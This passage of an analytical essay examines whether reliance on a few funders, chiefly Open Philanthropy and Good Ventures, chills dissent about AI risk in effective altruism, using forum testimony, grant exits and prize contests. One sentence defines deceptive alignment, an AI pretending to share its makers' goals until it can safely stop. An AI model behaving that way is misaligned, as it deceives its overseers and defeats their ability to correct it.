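Some critics have had a much better experience. David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford, announced to the forum in *New blog* (Thorstad, 2022) that he was starting a blog about his doubts about effective altruism. Some months later he wrote that he was continually surprised by how receptive effective altruists were. They invited him to speak at conferences, and many of them, perhaps most of his readers, read his criticisms from beginning to end. He found them more open and tolerant than many other communities he belonged to, including other highly educated ones. He also said that he had been frightened at times, had to adjust how he spoke to be heard, and could not promise he would never face a sanction.

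Thorstad's criticism is deep by the standard of *Doing EA Better*, since he attacks longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. He also seems to have less at stake than most grantees. He asked for $1,000 through Manifund to cover two years of running costs for his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, with no salary, and said that the Templeton Foundation paid for his unrelated work. In the same request he joked that readers who think near-term existential risk is very high might count him among the worst people ever born. One would expect a critic in his position to speak freely, so his experience is better evidence of how effective altruists treat a well-placed critic than of how a junior grantee would fare.

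Another philosopher who had publicly criticised parts of the movement found doing so stressful and often unpleasant, even though he has a doctorate and may seem to enjoy arguing. He knew many people who found longtermism implausible but had decided it would be unwise to say so. He thought their decision was rational because they had little to gain and perhaps much to lose. He suggested that funders might not notice this because they tend to work with people who mostly agree with them and feel safe raising small objections. Funders hear these objections, conclude that everyone feels free to speak, and mistake the silence of people further away for agreement.

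### Criticism of organisations and funders

Gaensbauer complained that it was hard to criticise organisations. He had been in the movement for ten years and had long wanted to write about how its members could do more good, but he expected people to treat any suggestion as sabotage. He asked a friend to imagine telling an organisation that 60% of its work could not be better and another 20% could use some adjustment, then asking the reasons for the rest. The friend thought someone might get away with saying this, but that "it would be hard". Gaensbauer gave no example of anyone who had suffered for such a comment and acknowledged that he was offering no specifics.

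Several readers replied that they recognised nothing in this description. One had seen organisations list their own failings and make substantial reforms after criticism, although he thought people would be more defensive about public criticism that was personal or questioned their values. He added that "hard" could mean anything from an organisation ignoring advice to its staff withholding jobs from the person who gave it. Another had found that effective altruists mostly reward good criticism with respect, and offered to bet $10 that the articles would be well received if their arguments were sound. He admitted that he had rarely dealt with large organisations and asked for data on how common the fear was.

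The most detailed account of fear of a funder comes from an employee of an organisation that received significant money from Open Philanthropy. In *Why People Use Burner Accounts* (2023), the employee explains why they questioned grants only under a false name. They liked to think Open Philanthropy had no blacklist, but if there was even a 1–20% chance that it did, they did not want to risk their organisation's funding and their own living.

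The expected cost varies twentyfold across that range. In the earlier example of a $450,000 grant with a one in five chance of replacement, it is $3,600 if the chance of losing the grant is 1%, and $72,000 if the chance is 20%. The true figure should be lower than either, because a blacklist might exist without the employee being on it.

The employee offers little direct evidence that Open Philanthropy has a blacklist. A friend of theirs applied for an Open Philanthropy scholarship and was told in feedback that they were not "truth-seeking" enough. The post once included an anecdote about a blacklist elsewhere, but the employee removed it at someone's request. The employee also claimed that a conference had overspent in 2022 and that Open Philanthropy had bailed it out. The conference's organiser replied with the approval dates of its three grants, all before the event, and the employee withdrew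 the claim. The error has no bearing on whether the employee was afraid, but it is a good reason to be wary of the parts of such accounts that are based on rumour. It also shows a drawback of pushing critics into anonymity, since the employee would probably not have published the claim if they had felt able to ask the organiser first.

People may use pseudonyms for reasons other than fear of a funder. One person who used a pseudonym for a critical post about relationships within the movement said that *Doing EA Better* had not captured their reasons, and that spreading funding decisions among more people would not have persuaded them to use their real name.

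In early 2023, Ozzie Gooen, who works on ways to evaluate projects that aim to improve the long-term future, said that funders made him very nervous, even though he had done some grantmaking himself, knew many of them personally and respected most of them. He blamed the situation more than the people. There were only a few funders and their opinions seemed correlated, so someone who did not know them well could feel that upsetting one meant a lifetime ban from the movement's senior jobs. He thought that the people with the best criticisms generally kept quiet, and that those who spoke loudly had less to lose and often less to contribute.

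A former grantmaker from outside the movement, apparently Stuart Buck, made a similar point in a comment on the forum. Buck spent about nine years at the foundation Arnold Ventures, where he was vice-president of research. The commenter had seen that grantees who depend too heavily on one funder have an incentive to please it and keep quiet about possible criticisms. He thought Open Philanthropy was more transparent and more welcoming of criticism than almost any other philanthropy, but that people still found it intimidating. For example, he said nobody had asked why its programme for adding money to other foundations' grants had given $70 million to the Gates Foundation, which had an endowment of $55 billion. He acknowledged that there might be a good reason for the grant, but said anyone else who gave money to Gates would have faced questions.

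Critics may also have to distinguish a funder's staff from its donor. In an exchange after the 2024 American election, a commenter who had spent years discussing grants with Open Philanthropy's staff agreed that the staff were happy to work with people highly critical of them. His best guess was that Good Ventures was much less tolerant, and that public criticism of Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz could well affect whether a grant went through. He thought criticising Open Philanthropy itself was much less risky. He named no grant that had failed because of such criticism. If grantees share his view, reassurance from the staff will not remove their fear.

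Some grantees adapt to a funder before any disagreement arises. Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, wrote in 2026 that he had sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. His account is first-hand, which makes it better evidence than most, but his article covers every cause that Coefficient Giving supports, and he doesn't say whether the meetings were about AI safety. His advisory business and the small fund he runs could also gain if donors took his advice to spread their money more widely, a conflict of interest that he disclosed. Another member of the movement described an organisation that made a major change to its strategy after about three sentences of written feedback from a funder, without talking to anyone about it.

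Asking what a major funder will think is ordinary prudence when deciding whether to open an office. It would be more worrying if researchers asked this about a conclusion, but neither report includes an example of that.

Other fields with a dominant funder have produced similar complaints. In February 2008, *The New York Times* reported on an internal memorandum by Arata Kochi, who ran the World Health Organization's malaria programme. Kochi warned that the Gates Foundation's growing dominance of malaria research could stifle the diversity of scientists' views. He wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a cartel" in which each scientist's funding was linked to that of the others. Each therefore had an interest in protecting the others' work, he argued, and independent reviewers were becoming hard to find.

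Tadataka Yamada, who led the foundation's global health programme, disagreed, saying that the foundation did not hold scientists captive or second-guess them and that it encouraged outside review. Kochi could speak bluntly because the foundation did not pay for his research. But he also had a stake in the dispute, since he believed the foundation was taking over his own organisation's role in setting health policy. His complaint could be valid even if nobody was afraid. If every qualified reviewer of a proposal has the same funder as the applicant, criticism can become scarce simply because nobody benefits from it.

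### Doubts about the size of AI risk

The clearest testimony about estimates of AI risk comes from another forum exchange, in late 2024 or the first half of 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky had contrasted his own message, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, with the milder statement that there is a worryingly high chance of that outcome. He seemed to think people chose the milder version largely out of concern about what one can say in polite company. If he was right, people with high estimates were understating them.

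A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team replied that this was not true of him. He had thought since 2010, on his own reading of the arguments, that if anyone built superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose nearly all their power. He was less sure after giving weight to other people's views. He attributed his disagreement with Yudkowsky to how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology, and said that people who held the stronger view should argue for it loudly and repeatedly. He was speaking only for himself, but his reply gives a researcher with a high estimate of the risk little reason to fear losing her grant.

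A sceptic who writes as titotal replied that effective altruists instead felt "massive social pressure" to take arguments for AI doom seriously, and that someone who secretly thought the idea was nonsense might well offer the milder statement out of politeness. A third participant thought that both things happened, with some believers softening their views for outsiders and some doubters exaggerating their concern to insiders. He compared it to a community that agrees on a minimum wage of $15 an hour, where members who want $0 and members who want $40 may both feel pressure to moderate their views.

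Another sceptic in the exchange disagreed with titotal. He did not think people had unfairly maligned or censored his views much, and he did not personally feel the pressure titotal described, though he thought it unfortunate that people had largely ignored his arguments. Someone then pointed out that his estimate of the risk was probably close to the community's median, so he might not be a good test. He answered that his views differed from his colleagues' in other ways that should count at least as much. For example, he would accept somewhat more existential risk for faster AI progress, and he was largely comfortable with the prospect of humans losing control.

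Another participant, Vasco Grilo, gave a much lower figure under his own name. He put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in a million, roughly his chance of being killed by lightning over the same period. He also encouraged sceptics to offer public bets to people with extreme views.

None of these sceptics said that he had lost a grant or feared losing one. Titotal described social pressure to conform, which would remain even with a dozen equally large funders. He was also describing what he thought other people do, since he stated his own doubts openly, though under a pseudonym. The exchange is good evidence that someone could publish a very low estimate on the movement's own forum and get polite replies, but poor evidence of how a junior researcher would fare if their next grant depended on people who think the risk is high.

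Researchers may also stay silent because they expect to be ignored. Even one with a secure salary and no fear of anyone may not bother to spend a month writing up an argument if she thinks nobody will engage with it. One of Gaensbauer's readers, Matthew Dahlhausen, had met with apathy several times, and thought it was a much more common response to criticism than hostility and just as damaging. He wrote that a critic who did not share an organisation's perspective had to prove a great deal before anyone would pay attention, while someone who shared it could win people over with a few sentences in the right vocabulary.

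In 2023 another forum user described the response to critical posts about deceptive alignment, the idea that an AI system might pretend to share its makers' goals until it could safely stop pretending. A data scientist whom he considered very well qualified had written the posts. By his count, at most one or two of the comments dealt seriously with the arguments, at a time when pessimistic posts about new AI models were drawing plenty of attention. He concluded that AI safety researchers either ignored dissent or actively discouraged it, because they thought they had so little time left. The small number of serious comments supports the claim that they ignored dissent, but not that they actively discouraged it. Posts also attract few comments because they are technical, long or badly timed.

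### What nobody has counted

These accounts cannot show how common the fear is, because nobody knows how many people could have reported it. Suppose 2,000 people depend on a funder and 20 of them, or 1%, have said publicly that they are afraid of it. Frightened people have a reason not to say so, and if only one in 20 of them does, then 400 people, or 20%, are afraid. People who feel safe may not post about it, so the number of reassuring comments is not a reliable guide either.

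The accounts are also less independent of one another than they look. *Doing EA Better* and Gaensbauer both refer to what happened to Cremer and Kemp, and the former grantmaker cited the anonymity of *Doing EA Better* as a sign that people were intimidated, so a reader of all four might count one episode several times. Several accounts date from the months after FTX collapsed, when many members were angry with the movement's leaders and the movement had just lost one of its largest sources of money. Most are from 2021 to 2023, before Coefficient Giving tripled its spending on technical safety and before new funders appeared in 2026, so the fear could be stronger or weaker today.

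Unpublished work is even harder to count. Outsiders know about the pressure on Cremer and Kemp because the two published anyway. Authors who gave in to similar pressure would have left no paper and probably no public account. The published papers would look the same whether eight in ten authors persisted, leaving one abandoned paper for every four published, or only one in ten did, leaving nine for every one published. Many researchers would also drop an idea before writing a draft, and might not later remember having held it back.

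An organisation that asks for complaints and receives few may wrongly conclude that all is well. Gooen knew of several shared houses whose managers had a policy of asking victims of sexual abuse to speak up. Few did, and people in many of the houses assumed there was no problem. He later learned of serious incidents that victims had kept quiet about, partly because they did not trust the managers. He proposed that organisations survey the people around them about how comfortable they are giving feedback, instead of asking themselves whether they are open to it. He also ran some quick Twitter polls, but called the results very biased because the respondents were his own followers.

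Some people think the fear is mostly mistaken. *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, another post on the forum, argues that when people acting in good faith fear losing funding over their criticism, the cause is usually imposter syndrome, the feeling that one is less competent than others believe. It says dishonest people are right to be afraid. It also accepts that a funder could reasonably reject someone whose criticism revealed a serious failure of reasoning. That exception could be large, because a funder that is confident about AI risk may sincerely see an unusual estimate of that risk as such a failure.

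A survey could at least show how many people hold back, although the former grantmaker doubted that it would reveal much. Most people with a specific criticism cannot say much about it without making it obvious which grant they mean and who they are. One way around this is to ask a yes-or-no question and let chance protect the person who answers. Each researcher secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers yes whatever the truth is. If it lands tails, she says truthfully whether she has withheld an opinion about AI risk for fear of losing funding. Nobody can tell what any individual yes means, but if h is the share of researchers who have held back, the expected share of yes answers is

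1/2 + h/2.

If 120 of 200 researchers (60%) say yes, h is about 20%. The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 200 people, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The method also would not show what the opinions were, so one would need separate questions for people who thought the prevailing estimates were too high and people who thought they were too low.

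Researchers in another field have measured self-censorship directly. In 2003 members of the US Congress and a conservative pressure group attacked a set of grants from the National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, as a waste of public money. Many of the grants were for studies of sexual behaviour or drug use. The agency defended every grant and withdrew none. Joanna Kempner, a sociologist, later interviewed 30 of the scientists about how they had reacted and used their answers to design a survey, which 82 completed. She published the results as *The Chilling Effect* in 2008.

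About half of the scientists said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications. About a quarter had dropped whole topics from their research. Four had moved to more secure jobs, either outside universities or in posts with a guaranteed salary. About a tenth said the controversy had made them more determined to finish their research and publicise it.

Kempner could calculate these rates because the controversy had produced a list of the people it affected. She also asked about specific actions, which are easier to report accurately than a general feeling of fear. Her distinction between words and topics is useful because a scientist who deletes a word from an application may still do the same study and publish the same result, so the public loses much less than when she abandons the subject. In AI safety, the difference would be between a researcher who softens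 the wording of a low estimate of risk and one who never makes the estimate.

Kempner's study relied on scientists' accounts of their own behaviour some years after the event, and those with strong feelings about the controversy may have been more willing to take part. It had no comparison group of scientists whose grants had escaped attack, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. Politicians had also publicly singled out these scientists' grants, a threat unlike anything that AI safety researchers have reported, so her rates cannot substitute for the missing figures about AI safety. But none of the scientists who changed their research had lost a grant in the controversy, which is strong evidence that a funder's good conduct is not always enough to prevent a chilling effect.

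## Grants refused, withdrawn or restricted

Several people have said publicly that Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures stopped funding them or would reject their applications. None of the best-known cases shows a researcher losing a grant because of her estimate of AI risk. The disputes were about politics, public image, strategy and how much the donors could take on. They are easy to mistake for disputes about risk estimates because people with unusual estimates often have unusual politics or strategies too.

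Suppose a group believes AI will probably kill everyone, campaigns in public for a pause in AI development and has attacked its funder in print. If the funder turns it down, and the work is not simply weak, there are four possible grounds:

- The funder thinks the group's estimate is wrong. It would have paid people with a more ordinary estimate to do the same work.
- The funder objects to the strategy. It may share the estimate but doubt that a pause, a public campaign or criticism of AI companies will help.
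- The donor does not want the public to associate him with the group, even if he thinks its work is useful.
- The funder resents the group's criticism and would have paid if the group had kept quiet.

To tell which reason applied, an outsider would need to compare the group with a similar one that differs in one respect, such as a group that has the same estimate but works quietly with officials.

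### The exits of 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. By default, it would not enter new causes. It said that it had taken on too much by expanding rapidly, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt more committed to. It also wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made it.

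Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. By that estimate, its exits came to less than $30 million a year, a small share of its giving, but the lost funding could be most of a small organisation's income.

The announcement did not name the sub-causes. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum listed wild animal welfare, gene editing, digital minds (research on whether AI systems could matter morally), and the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. Another foundation promised to fund Rethink Priorities' insect research through 2026, but the organisation's other projects in these areas had no secure funding.

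Habryka's own organisation, Lightcone, also lost access to the money. It runs LessWrong, the main website of the rationality community, whose members try to improve their reasoning and often work on AI safety. He complained that Good Ventures had blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions, rather than really withdrawing from topics. In his view, a group linked to anything blacklisted could not get money even for unrelated work on AI safety.

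Moskovitz answered him at length on the forum. He later deleted his account, so his comments now appear as anonymous, according to *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode in which Habryka set out his case. Moskovitz said he had cut areas where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was high. He had first tried objecting to individual grants, but he could not predict well enough at the time which ones he would regret, so he cut whole areas instead. He felt responsible for what grantees did, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the choice to its staff.

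Moskovitz gave an example of how a grant could cause him trouble later. In 2019 he and Tuna funded a San Francisco group for work unrelated to Chesa Boudin, the controversial district attorney it later supported. Many residents blamed the couple for Boudin, although Moskovitz had not voted for him, and a public statement did little to change their minds.

Moskovitz's account is fairly strong evidence that reputation affected grants, because he is the donor. But he thought that talk of public relations left out other burdens, such as the energy he spent making, explaining and defending decisions. He also says nothing in it about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The closest case is digital minds, where a researcher could lose funding for taking a question about AI seriously. He worried that such work would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the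 *Terminator* films, although he hoped another donor would fund it.

Habryka also told Moskovitz that the decisions had made Open Philanthropy's own staff, who were grantmakers rather than researchers, more guarded. Moskovitz accepted that if this was right, there was "empirically a chilling effect". He said he had not intended it and offered to try to reduce it.

Good Ventures has since relaxed some of the limits. Open Philanthropy reported in October 2025 that it was now willing to support work on digital minds, and to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and research on the long-term future case by case.

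### Habryka's charge and Muehlhauser's reply

Habryka's most serious charge is that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well affect whether a grant went through. He made it in the forum exchange after the 2024 American election, calling it his best guess, and did not say what it was based on.

In the podcast he described how a grant could fail without anyone wanting to punish the applicant. He said Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation from about mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a project had to be obviously safe, not just safe, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, warned listeners that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

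If Habryka is right about this, a proposal based on an unusual view of AI risk would be at a disadvantage simply because the view takes time to explain. A programme officer with few chances to talk to the donor would save them for easier cases, so the proposal would never reach the stage at which Coefficient Giving counts approvals.

One commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected the claim that he was just protecting his reputation. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had been frustrated by particular misreadings but had confirmed the broad outline. Both descriptions fit what Moskovitz wrote.

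Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy grants at Open Philanthropy, had begun the post-election exchange by correcting what he saw as misconceptions. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down most of the opportunities it came across, often because it was the wrong funder or had other priorities that quarter, and that most guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, and that he thought this was normal.

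He also pointed to the more than 20 other donors that Open Philanthropy advised on catastrophic risks. It had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had dropped. But these donors made their own decisions and declined most of its recommendations. He considered Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible of the donors to AI work that Open Philanthropy advised.

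Muehlhauser wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre policy work to "several funders". A reader noticed that he had not said Good Ventures was one of them and asked whether this was deliberate. Muehlhauser said only after this question that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some of this work. The reader did not object to a donor avoiding causes that conflicted with his values, but argued that a funder this important should be open about it, so that people could plan their careers and look for money elsewhere.

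The two men's positions by the end of the exchange were as follows.

| Point | Habryka | Muehlhauser |
|---|---|---|
| Right-of-centre AI policy | Good Ventures avoided anything even slightly right of centre | Conceded that it avoided some advocacy of this kind, but said the limits were fuzzy and much narrower |
| Change since 2023 | Good Ventures no longer followed Open Philanthropy's advice as it once had | Agreed that a lot had changed, and that it was now misleading to say Open Philanthropy "funds" a group |
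| Other donors | Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced | Denied it, especially for his own team |
| Why little right-of-centre work got money | Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged people from starting it | Money was available, but good proposals were scarce |
| What a refusal said about quality | Until 2023 it usually meant that most staff thought the grant less cost-effective | Said this had never been true, because staff often disagreed |
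| Criticism of the donor | It could well cost a grant | Gave no answer |

The dispute about other donors is the easiest to check. Coefficient Giving later reported that it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024. When added to Habryka's figure of $600 million for Good Ventures, that is about 14% of the total, nearly three times his figure of 5%. He wanted to exclude money that donors would have given anyway, which could lower the share by an unknown amount. He also accepted that Good Ventures' share might be much lower in AI governance.

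Muehlhauser's silence about criticism of the donor is not an admission, because he was answering many points and had warned that he would have little time for comments. The charge of retaliation remains the guess of one well-informed person with a grievance.

Some of Habryka's other guesses have not held up. After the exits, he listed organisations and people he thought could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, including Redwood Research, though he said he was quite uncertain about Redwood. It now runs on a large grant from Coefficient Giving. The funder may have changed its policy since, but the case shows how hard it is even for a close observer to predict whom it will support.

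Habryka's list also included Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, and Robin Hanson, who has argued for years that fears of AI doom are overblown. If both men really were shut out, their estimates of AI risk are unlikely to be the reason. Habryka's explanation was that the funder avoided people who might say something strange or controversial.

### Moskovitz's money on Habryka's platform

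Habryka is a good test of whether the donor retaliates, because few critics would have been likelier targets. In the 2024 exchange he told Moskovitz that he thought the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were quite bad for the world, and the following year he criticised both organisations on the podcast.

In July 2026 Habryka launched a platform where donors can share applications and advice. His announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, lists Moskovitz among the first round's funders, with about $5 million, and gives a figure of $10 million over the first year if the round goes well. Habryka called the list tentative, and funders could withdraw until they locked in their amounts.

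Moskovitz keeps control of the money rather than granting it to Lightcone, and he can decide which of the platform's evaluators to follow, or ignore them all. Lightcone charges a 3% fee, so it would earn at most about $150,000 from $5 million. Another 2% goes to the evaluators whose recommendations the donor accepts, and Habryka is one of them.

But Moskovitz's participation was worth more to Habryka than the fee. Jaan Tallinn had offered $10 million on condition that other donors put in $10 million. Without Moskovitz, their listed pledges came to about $9.3 million. Moskovitz's $5 million took the total past the target, and so helped Habryka, a prominent critic, start a rival source of funding for AI safety. No funder on the platform can veto another's grant, so a group that Moskovitz dislikes could still get Tallinn's money in the same round.

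This is good evidence against a permanent ban on anyone who criticises Moskovitz. It is weaker evidence about how he or his advisers would treat an unknown researcher with no platform to offer and no other donor. It does not show that Lightcone could get another ordinary grant from Good Ventures. It also does little to explain why Lightcone lost its funding in 2024, when Good Ventures dropped a set of areas at once, including some whose grantees had never criticised it.

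### Researchers who think the danger is greater

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is the best-known organisation of people who think AI is very likely to kill everyone. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, and in 2020 about $7.7 million over two years, part of which came from another donor. By the time of his dispute with Muehlhauser, Habryka counted MIRI among the organisations that could no longer get such grants.

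Several changes after 2020 could explain why MIRI received no new grants. Yudkowsky became more openly despairing, MIRI turned from technical research towards public campaigning for a halt to AI development, and Good Ventures grew more careful about its associations. The lack of grants therefore doesn't establish that MIRI became too pessimistic for its funder. The funder had also supported MIRI earlier despite reservations about its research that were unrelated to its estimate of AI risk.

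Muehlhauser's opinions suggest that strategy matters more than the estimate of risk. He was the member of the AI governance team who answered Yudkowsky on the forum, and he read the arguments much as MIRI did. But he thought that most concrete progress came from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes, on things like export controls and company safety policies, and that public argument was a small part of the work. Someone with his views could decline to fund a campaign for a pause while agreeing with the campaigners about the danger.

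Another reason such groups got little from Open Philanthropy, he said, was that it was unsure how large the risk was and what would reduce it, so it had spent most of its AI money on training people and on basic research, and less on advocating particular measures. That preference would count against a campaign to speed AI up as much as one to stop it. In practice it disadvantages people with high estimates of the risk more, since someone who expects disaster soon has little use for a training programme that pays off in ten years.

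One forum commenter, who had no objection to Open Philanthropy playing politics, said he had seen it try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. He expected its staff to reply that the people involved were too inexperienced and might do harm, and he accepted that people who understood the risk often had little policy experience. He thought the interference had become less severe. In his view, people around the funder felt pressure to check with others before speaking and were criticised more for acting than for doing nothing. He named none of the efforts, so nobody can judge whether the staff were trying to suppress the message or to stop people who might have presented it badly.

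Tallinn has funded some work that Open Philanthropy would not. Another critic credited the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money, with supporting groups that organise a worried public to restrict dangerous AI development. Such groups can also apply to Lightcone Commons, where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, are evaluators.

Funders can also restrict a grantee's work without refusing it a grant. Habryka's impression was that FAR AI, a research organisation, had been unhappy when Open Philanthropy pushed it to focus on bringing people into the field, leaving less time for research it considered important. This is weak evidence because he was reporting what he thought another organisation felt. If it is accurate, FAR AI lost some freedom to choose its work while keeping its funding, and a list of grants would not show that restriction.

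### The ties to Anthropic

Some pessimists about AI risk think Anthropic is increasing the danger by building ever more capable systems. One of them said a few people had complained to him that Open Philanthropy made it harder to advocate AI safety policies in public, because it feared the effect on Anthropic. He asked readers for specific cases.

The ties behind this suspicion are public. Anthropic named Moskovitz as an investor when it announced its first funding round in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy for years, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and now works at Anthropic. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, so he was not neutral on this question.

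The plan to give shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation reduces the financial conflict, but not the conflicts created by marriages and friendships. Changing funder may not remove the conflict either, because Tallinn led the same investment round and Eric Schmidt took part in it.

According to Habryka, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and METR, which measures what AI systems can do, largely avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. He mentioned personal ties between ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, and Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. He argued that ARC and METR instead took up a large part of the money available from other donors, which made everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser accepted that some organisations might prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies.

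Even Habryka was fairly mild about whether the ties silence anyone. He thought criticising Anthropic was slightly risky for a grantee, mainly for one who said outright that the company was harmful and should stop. He considered a mixture of praise and criticism safe. In his view, Open Philanthropy had once been much more sensitive about such criticism but had become more reasonable, and its concern for its reputation did more damage elsewhere.

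Muehlhauser said he wanted more criticism of the leading AI companies, which he wrote were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions. He wrote that several grantees regularly criticised the companies in official communications, and that many senior employees of grantees regularly criticised them too. Organisations funded through Open Philanthropy also proposed policies that nearly all the companies opposed. When some readers doubted this, he posted examples that a colleague had collected.

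The list contained mistakes. Two of the critics wrote for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, which Open Philanthropy had never funded. Muehlhauser corrected this and pointed to a similar criticism by someone who did have a grant. A third critic, Eric Neyman, worked at ARC, which Open Philanthropy had funded in the past and said it would be willing to fund again.

Even without the mistakes, a collection of examples shows only that some grantees feel free to criticise AI companies. To find out whether the ties to Anthropic have an effect, someone would have to compare how often the same grantees criticise Anthropic and its competitors for similar conduct. If they criticised Anthropic noticeably less often, the reason could be fear or a sincere belief that it is the more careful company.

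### Why a refusal rarely reveals its reason

Funders have reasons not to tell a researcher why she lost a grant. Detailed feedback takes time and invites argument. Moskovitz said he would not explain particular decisions and would choose to be "less legible", because people used the extra information to attack him. The programme officer who writes to the applicant may not know the donor's reasons.

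Low acceptance rates also make it hard to tell whether a funder turned down a critic because of her views. Suppose a funder accepts 10% of new applications, and an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that it accepts only 5% of those from its critics. If a critic is turned down, the observer should raise that 20% only to about 21%, because the funder would probably have refused her anyway. If she gets a grant, the observer should lower it to about 11%. A single grant to a critic is therefore much stronger evidence against bias than a single refusal is for it.

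A lost renewal is more revealing. Suppose an observer sees a 20% chance that the funder penalizes critics, renewing only 40% of their grants instead of its usual 80%. One critic's lost renewal should raise that estimate to about 43%. This assumes that the funder decided on her grant individually. When Good Ventures left whole sub-causes in 2024, it dropped critics and admirers alike, so the loss of a grant in one of those areas is almost no evidence of how it treats criticism.

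## Dissent that funders have paid for

Two funders have offered prizes to people who could change their minds about AI risk. One of them, Open Philanthropy, also financed an institute whose forecasters included people with far lower estimates of the risk than the funder's own staff. A funder that punished every dissenter would have no reason to pay for such disagreement. The payments are weaker evidence of how a funder would treat a grantee who depends on its money and publishes an unwelcome estimate uninvited.

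### The Future Fund's offer

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed its assumptions about AI. Beckstead and colleagues wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022) that their interest in AI rested on very difficult judgement calls that others had not examined enough. They thought it really possible that the whole subject was a "misguided sideshow", that they should focus on AI even more, or that they were working on the wrong parts of it, and they strongly suspected that at least one of these was true.

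The Fund published its estimates on questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply do any job a person can do. It also said how far an entrant would have to move those estimates to win $500,000.

| Claim | The Fund's estimate | Move it down to | Or up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, people lose control of it and humanity dies out or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
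| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

Moving either of the first two below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million.

The Fund's terms made the task slightly easier for people arguing for a lower probability than for people arguing for a higher one. A probability of 15% equals odds of 15 to 85. Lowering it to 7% means dividing those odds by about 2.3, while raising it to 35% means multiplying them by about 3.1. For the $1.5 million prize, the factors are about 5.7 and 17.

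The sums were large enough to outweigh a considerable cost of voicing disagreement. In the earlier example, a researcher with a $450,000 grant faced an expected loss of $10,800 from speaking, while a 1% chance of winning $1.5 million has an expected value of $15,000.

The Fund would judge the entries itself, and it admitted that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would acknowledge that this had been a mistake. A panel of superforecasters chosen by the company Good Judgment would therefore read some of the entries independently. If the panel thought the Fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the largest prizes, the Fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000, with a limit of one such payment per question.

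The Fund's judgments of earlier criticism give some idea of how high its standard was. Nick Beckstead, whose personal estimates the Fund used, largely agreed with a report by Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. He found several people's reviews of that report helpful to varying degrees but said that none would have won a large prize. He and his colleagues thought some older sceptical work might have earned $200,000, including a 2011 critique by Robin Hanson and a 2012 critique by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, so his criticism evidently did him no lasting harm, but in 2012 he was running GiveWell and did not need an AI safety grant.

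FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the contest's December deadline, and the Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. He advised entrants to save their work for a replacement contest that Open Philanthropy had decided to hold.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy stepped in within weeks. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) explained that Open Philanthropy did not want people's existing work to go to waste. Work published since the day of the Future Fund's announcement would be eligible, but the contest would have less money and different judges.

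The contest opened in March 2023 with two questions, which Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, set out:

1. What is the probability that AGI is developed by 1 January 2043?
2. If AGI is developed by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

According to the *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, the judges were employees and contractors of Open Philanthropy. They gave each essay two scores out of ten, one for uncovering considerations that changed a judge's beliefs (67% of the total) and one for clarifying the concepts involved (33%). The contest therefore mainly rewarded changing judges' beliefs, which a funder has reason to value even when it usually rates dissenters lower.

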